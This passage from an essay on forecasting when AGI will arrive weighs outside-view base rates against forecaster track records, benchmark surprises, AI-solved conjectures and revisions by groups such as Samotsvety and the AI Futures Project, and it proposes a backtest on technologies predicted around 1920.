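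The overlap between models' forecasts and people's forecasts is even greater. Cotra's personal forecast came from her own model with revised inputs, and the staff who trusted the model tended to trust her forecast too. Samotsvety's dates had moved earlier, largely because its members had switched from outside-view to inside-view models. Epoch AI was right to report its two results separately, 27% for models and 57% for people. Averaging them would give a moderate-looking 42% but would count Cotra's model at least twice.

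The forecasts also concern different events. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that forecasters of human-level AI rarely specify exactly what the machines must be able to do. It suggested more precise targets, such as machines that could replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year of training. A forecaster worried about losing control of AI might care more about its skill at AI research, computer security and negotiation.

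Because of these differences, forecasts need to be converted to a common definition of AGI before they are averaged. Samotsvety's members gave a 60% chance that by 2050 a system would exist that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that any AGI in Davidson's sense could pass this test, and that if a system that can pass it exists by 2050, there is a 70% chance that AGI does too. The 60% then converts to a 42% chance of AGI by 2050. The 70% is a guess, but using the 60% unconverted assumes 100% in its place.

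## Checking the weights against what has happened since

A forecaster who split the weight in 2021 between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 would learn little about which is right from six more years without AGI, up to the end of 2026. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another six was 163/169, or 96.4%, under the 1/100 rule and 1063/1069, or 99.4%, under the 1/1000 rule. The ratio of these chances is 1.03, so the six years shift the odds toward the 1/1000 rule by only that factor.

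The evidence would favor the pessimistic rule by a factor of two only after about 235 years without AGI, in 2255. Even the arrival of AGI between 2021 and 2026 would have favored the optimistic rule by only about 6 to 1. Checking the weights sooner requires other evidence, such as how much effort has gone into AI, whether the patterns in the reference classes still hold, and how well people have predicted AI's progress so far.

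### Money and researchers

Davidson's central forecast assumed that AI research would grow by 11% a year and that spending on the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036. His high forecast allowed $100 billion. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, or $1 billion in less than four days. Revenue doesn't show what any one system cost, because the companies also pay for staff, experiments and running models for customers. But $1 billion now looks far too low for 2036, and $100 billion no longer looks absurd.

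Correcting the budget changes the forecast only slightly. Raising it from $100 million to $100 billion increased the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13% under the rule that compares computers with researchers. A tenfold error therefore changes that rule's estimate by about two percentage points, and the computation rules together had only 30% of the starting weight in the central forecast.

The number of researchers has become a poorer measure of effort since 2021, because AI systems now do some of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup. The update converts this to a factor of 1.7 from AI alone.

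If that factor applied to the whole field, each year would contain 1.7 times as many trials as Davidson assumed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 would then rise from 5.3% to 8.7%. That is a large relative increase, but corrected inputs alone don't justify thinking AGI is more likely than not by 2036.

### Conjectures that AI has solved

The class of mathematical conjectures has a more serious problem, because its solving rate of about 1 in 170 per year reflects what human mathematicians could do. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.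 Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Adding the new proofs to the record and recalculating the rate would be misleading. The conjectures were settled faster because AI had improved, and the class was supposed to help predict AI progress. Suppose AI settles 20 of 100 open conjectures in a year, so that the yearly rate jumps to 1 in 5. Using 1/5 as the first-trial probability for AGI would imply, absurdly, that the researchers of 1956 had even odds of building it by 1960.

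It is better to end the class before AI began to contribute much, and keep 1/170 as a record of human effort. The proofs then count separately, as evidence about AI. If a forecaster thinks such results were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 2.7% from the two-rule hyperprior becomes 22%. If they were three times as likely, it becomes 8%. The right ratio depends on how much the forecaster thinks mathematics resembles other work. Someone who thinks AI does well at mathematics mainly because a computer can check the answers could reasonably choose a low one.

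Future researchers will have AI to help them, so a purely human record may be too slow a guide to the years ahead. But anyone who has already raised the number of trials per year to reflect AI's help would count that help twice by also raising the solving rate. AI's help will complicate other reference classes too. If researchers use AI to make fusion power work, for example, its completion time will no longer show how long such a project takes without AI.

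The proofs also partly support Davidson's doubts about this class. AI has solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, but it is still not AGI, which would be able to do virtually every cognitive task. Solving hard conjectures and building AGI are therefore less alike than they might have seemed.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts until the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

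| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

About thirty superforecasters answered the question, but only five AI experts did.

Davidson's model, with yearly trials and 66 failures by the end of 2022, can convert these forecasts into first-trial probabilities. The superforecasters' 1% by 2030 implies about 1/730, toward the pessimistic end of his range, and the AI experts' 9% implies about 1/16, well outside it. But the superforecasters' 20.5% by 2050 implies about 1/44, so no single first-trial probability fits both of their forecasts. They expected the yearly chance of AGI to rise, as Hanson thought it should, whereas in Davidson's model it always falls.

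The small probabilities may not mean much. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that requires cheap AI to replace human labor completely or to transform the world as much as that would. That is lower than their answer to the Bostrom question for 2050.

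Nobody can score the 1% until 2030 has passed, but some of the tournament's other AI questions have resolved. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the levels that AI reached on four benchmarks by 2025, while experts gave 24.6%. The outcomes favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1 on a typical question. If the four questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 41 to 1, but the same general progress probably drove all four results, so the true ratio is likely to be much closer to 2.5 to 1.

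If a forecaster had given equal weight to the superforecasters and the AI experts, multiplying the experts' odds by 2.5 would raise their weight to about 72%. The combined forecast of AGI would rise from 5% to 7% for 2030 and from 33% to 39% for 2050. Even a clear difference in accuracy leaves the 2030 forecast low, because the experts didn't expect AGI by then either.

Todd compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. Several of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

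| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
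| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel on both tests. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took between six and eighteen.

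In explaining his misses, Todd notes that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend. He often picked a number about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so the weight he gave to the longer record made his forecasts worse. Giving it that weight wasn't necessarily a mistake at the time, but treating equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equally hard was. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

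How much forecasters underestimated AI progress evidently depends on which forecasters are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but their forecasts were too low by 13 points on simple computer tasks and by 20 points on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Their median for FrontierMath was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

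### Does being wrong about benchmarks matter?

Predicting benchmark scores or revenue is different from predicting when AGI will arrive. To predict next year's benchmark score, a forecaster mainly needs to know how fast AI is improving. Predicting AGI also requires knowing how much further AI has to improve, and a forecaster can be right about that while being wrong about the speed. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. GDP and employment are arguably closer to AGI's expected effects than a mathematics test is.

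Public predictions about AI have also often been too optimistic. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four had not come true by their deadlines: Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will also prove too optimistic, and that this will be clear by the middle of 2027.

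*AI 2027* was also too early, despite its low revenue forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for a very fast 2025, but by August found that progress on METR's measure was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

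These two kinds of error are compatible. The forecasts that were too optimistic were mostly about AI replacing people or outdoing them at everything, while those that were too pessimistic were mostly about test scores. A forecaster who underestimated nearly every score should probably assume faster progress, and so an earlier date for AGI. But the failed predictions about radiologists and office agents are a reason not to make the date earlier by the same proportion, because good test results have taken a while to turn into useful work.

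### How forecasters have moved their weights

Samotsvety (2023) made one of the fastest shifts on record. Its previous forecast gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within twenty years, by late 2042. By January 2023, the team's average forecast was 31% by 2030, with a median date of 2041. Some members still gave substantial weight to Davidson's model and Laplace's rule, but the team as a whole had begun to rely more on imagining progress year by year and on the chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Its members had also spent more time using the latest systems.

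Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the outside view gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2042 and the inside view gave 60%. A forecast of 32% then implies a weight of 44% on the inside view, and a forecast of 50% implies a weight of 80%. The team's new experience with AI could justify part of such a shift. But as Samotsvety acknowledges, the team's good track record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year, so it doesn't show that the team is good at choosing these weights.

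The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
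| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In 2021, Lifland was correcting for the suspicion that people interested in AI are biased toward early dates. Over the next four years his median moved earlier at every step, by 29 years in total. If a forecaster is using evidence well, nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so a long run in one direction suggests that the original correction was too large. (It is only one person's record, though, and most of the revisions had a common cause, the success of large language models.)

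Both men pushed their forecasts later during 2025, partly because they corrected their models and progress was slower than they had expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. They had shortened their estimates of how long AI's task length takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the task length he thought AI would need before it could replace a company's software engineers from three years to one. If task length doubles every four months, that judgment alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

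By August, the group was averaging three ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, based on task length, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found the agreement between the three encouraging. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. But the same people had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and AI Futures Project admits they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

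The whole group now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If the true speedup is close to 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, much of this revision was premature.

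Other forecasters revised their dates at the same times. FutureSearch found that most of those it tracks gave later dates during 2025, with Todd the only exception, and that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These revisions are not independent confirmations, because the forecasters watch the same benchmarks and read each other's work. Lifland was also one of Samotsvety's leaders, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

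### A test on the technologies of 1920

Davidson called his arguments for the first-trial probability "merely suggestive" and thought much more empirical work could be done. He proposed testing the method on technologies people were predicting around 1920. None of the weights in his three mixtures came from such a test.

A fair test would start with collecting predictions from books, magazines and scientific papers of the time, before looking up what happened. A list from memory would include television and space travel but leave out the ideas that came to nothing. People who see only the 1920 descriptions would then decide which technologies had a serious field of research behind them. The tester would use each rule to estimate the probability that researchers would succeed by certain dates, then score those probabilities against the outcomes.

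Suppose the list has forty technologies whose development began in 1920, and that twelve of them (30%) existed by 1970. (These numbers are invented.) A lower Brier score is better:

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 50 years | Expected successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 33.6% | 13.4 | 0.211 |
| 1/300 | 14.3% | 5.7 | 0.235 |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1.9 | 0.274 |

If the forty outcomes were independent, they would favor 1/100 over 1/300 by about 22 to 1, and over 1/1000 by about 600,000 to 1. Real technologies depend on one another, so the true ratios would be smaller, but still far more informative than the 1.03 from six years of waiting.

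The test could also show whether the yearly chance falls over time. Of the 13.4 successes that the 1/100 rule predicts, about eight should come in the first 25 years and five in the next 25. If there were three and then nine, the total would be about right but the timing would be wrong, and Hanson's criticism of the model would look much stronger.

But most of the forty technologies would be much less ambitious than AGI, so a high success rate for better radios or faster aircraft would be weak evidence about AGI. Restricting the list to technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform society might leave only five. If one of those five had succeeded by 1970, the result would favor 1/100 over 1/1000 by just 1.7 to 1.
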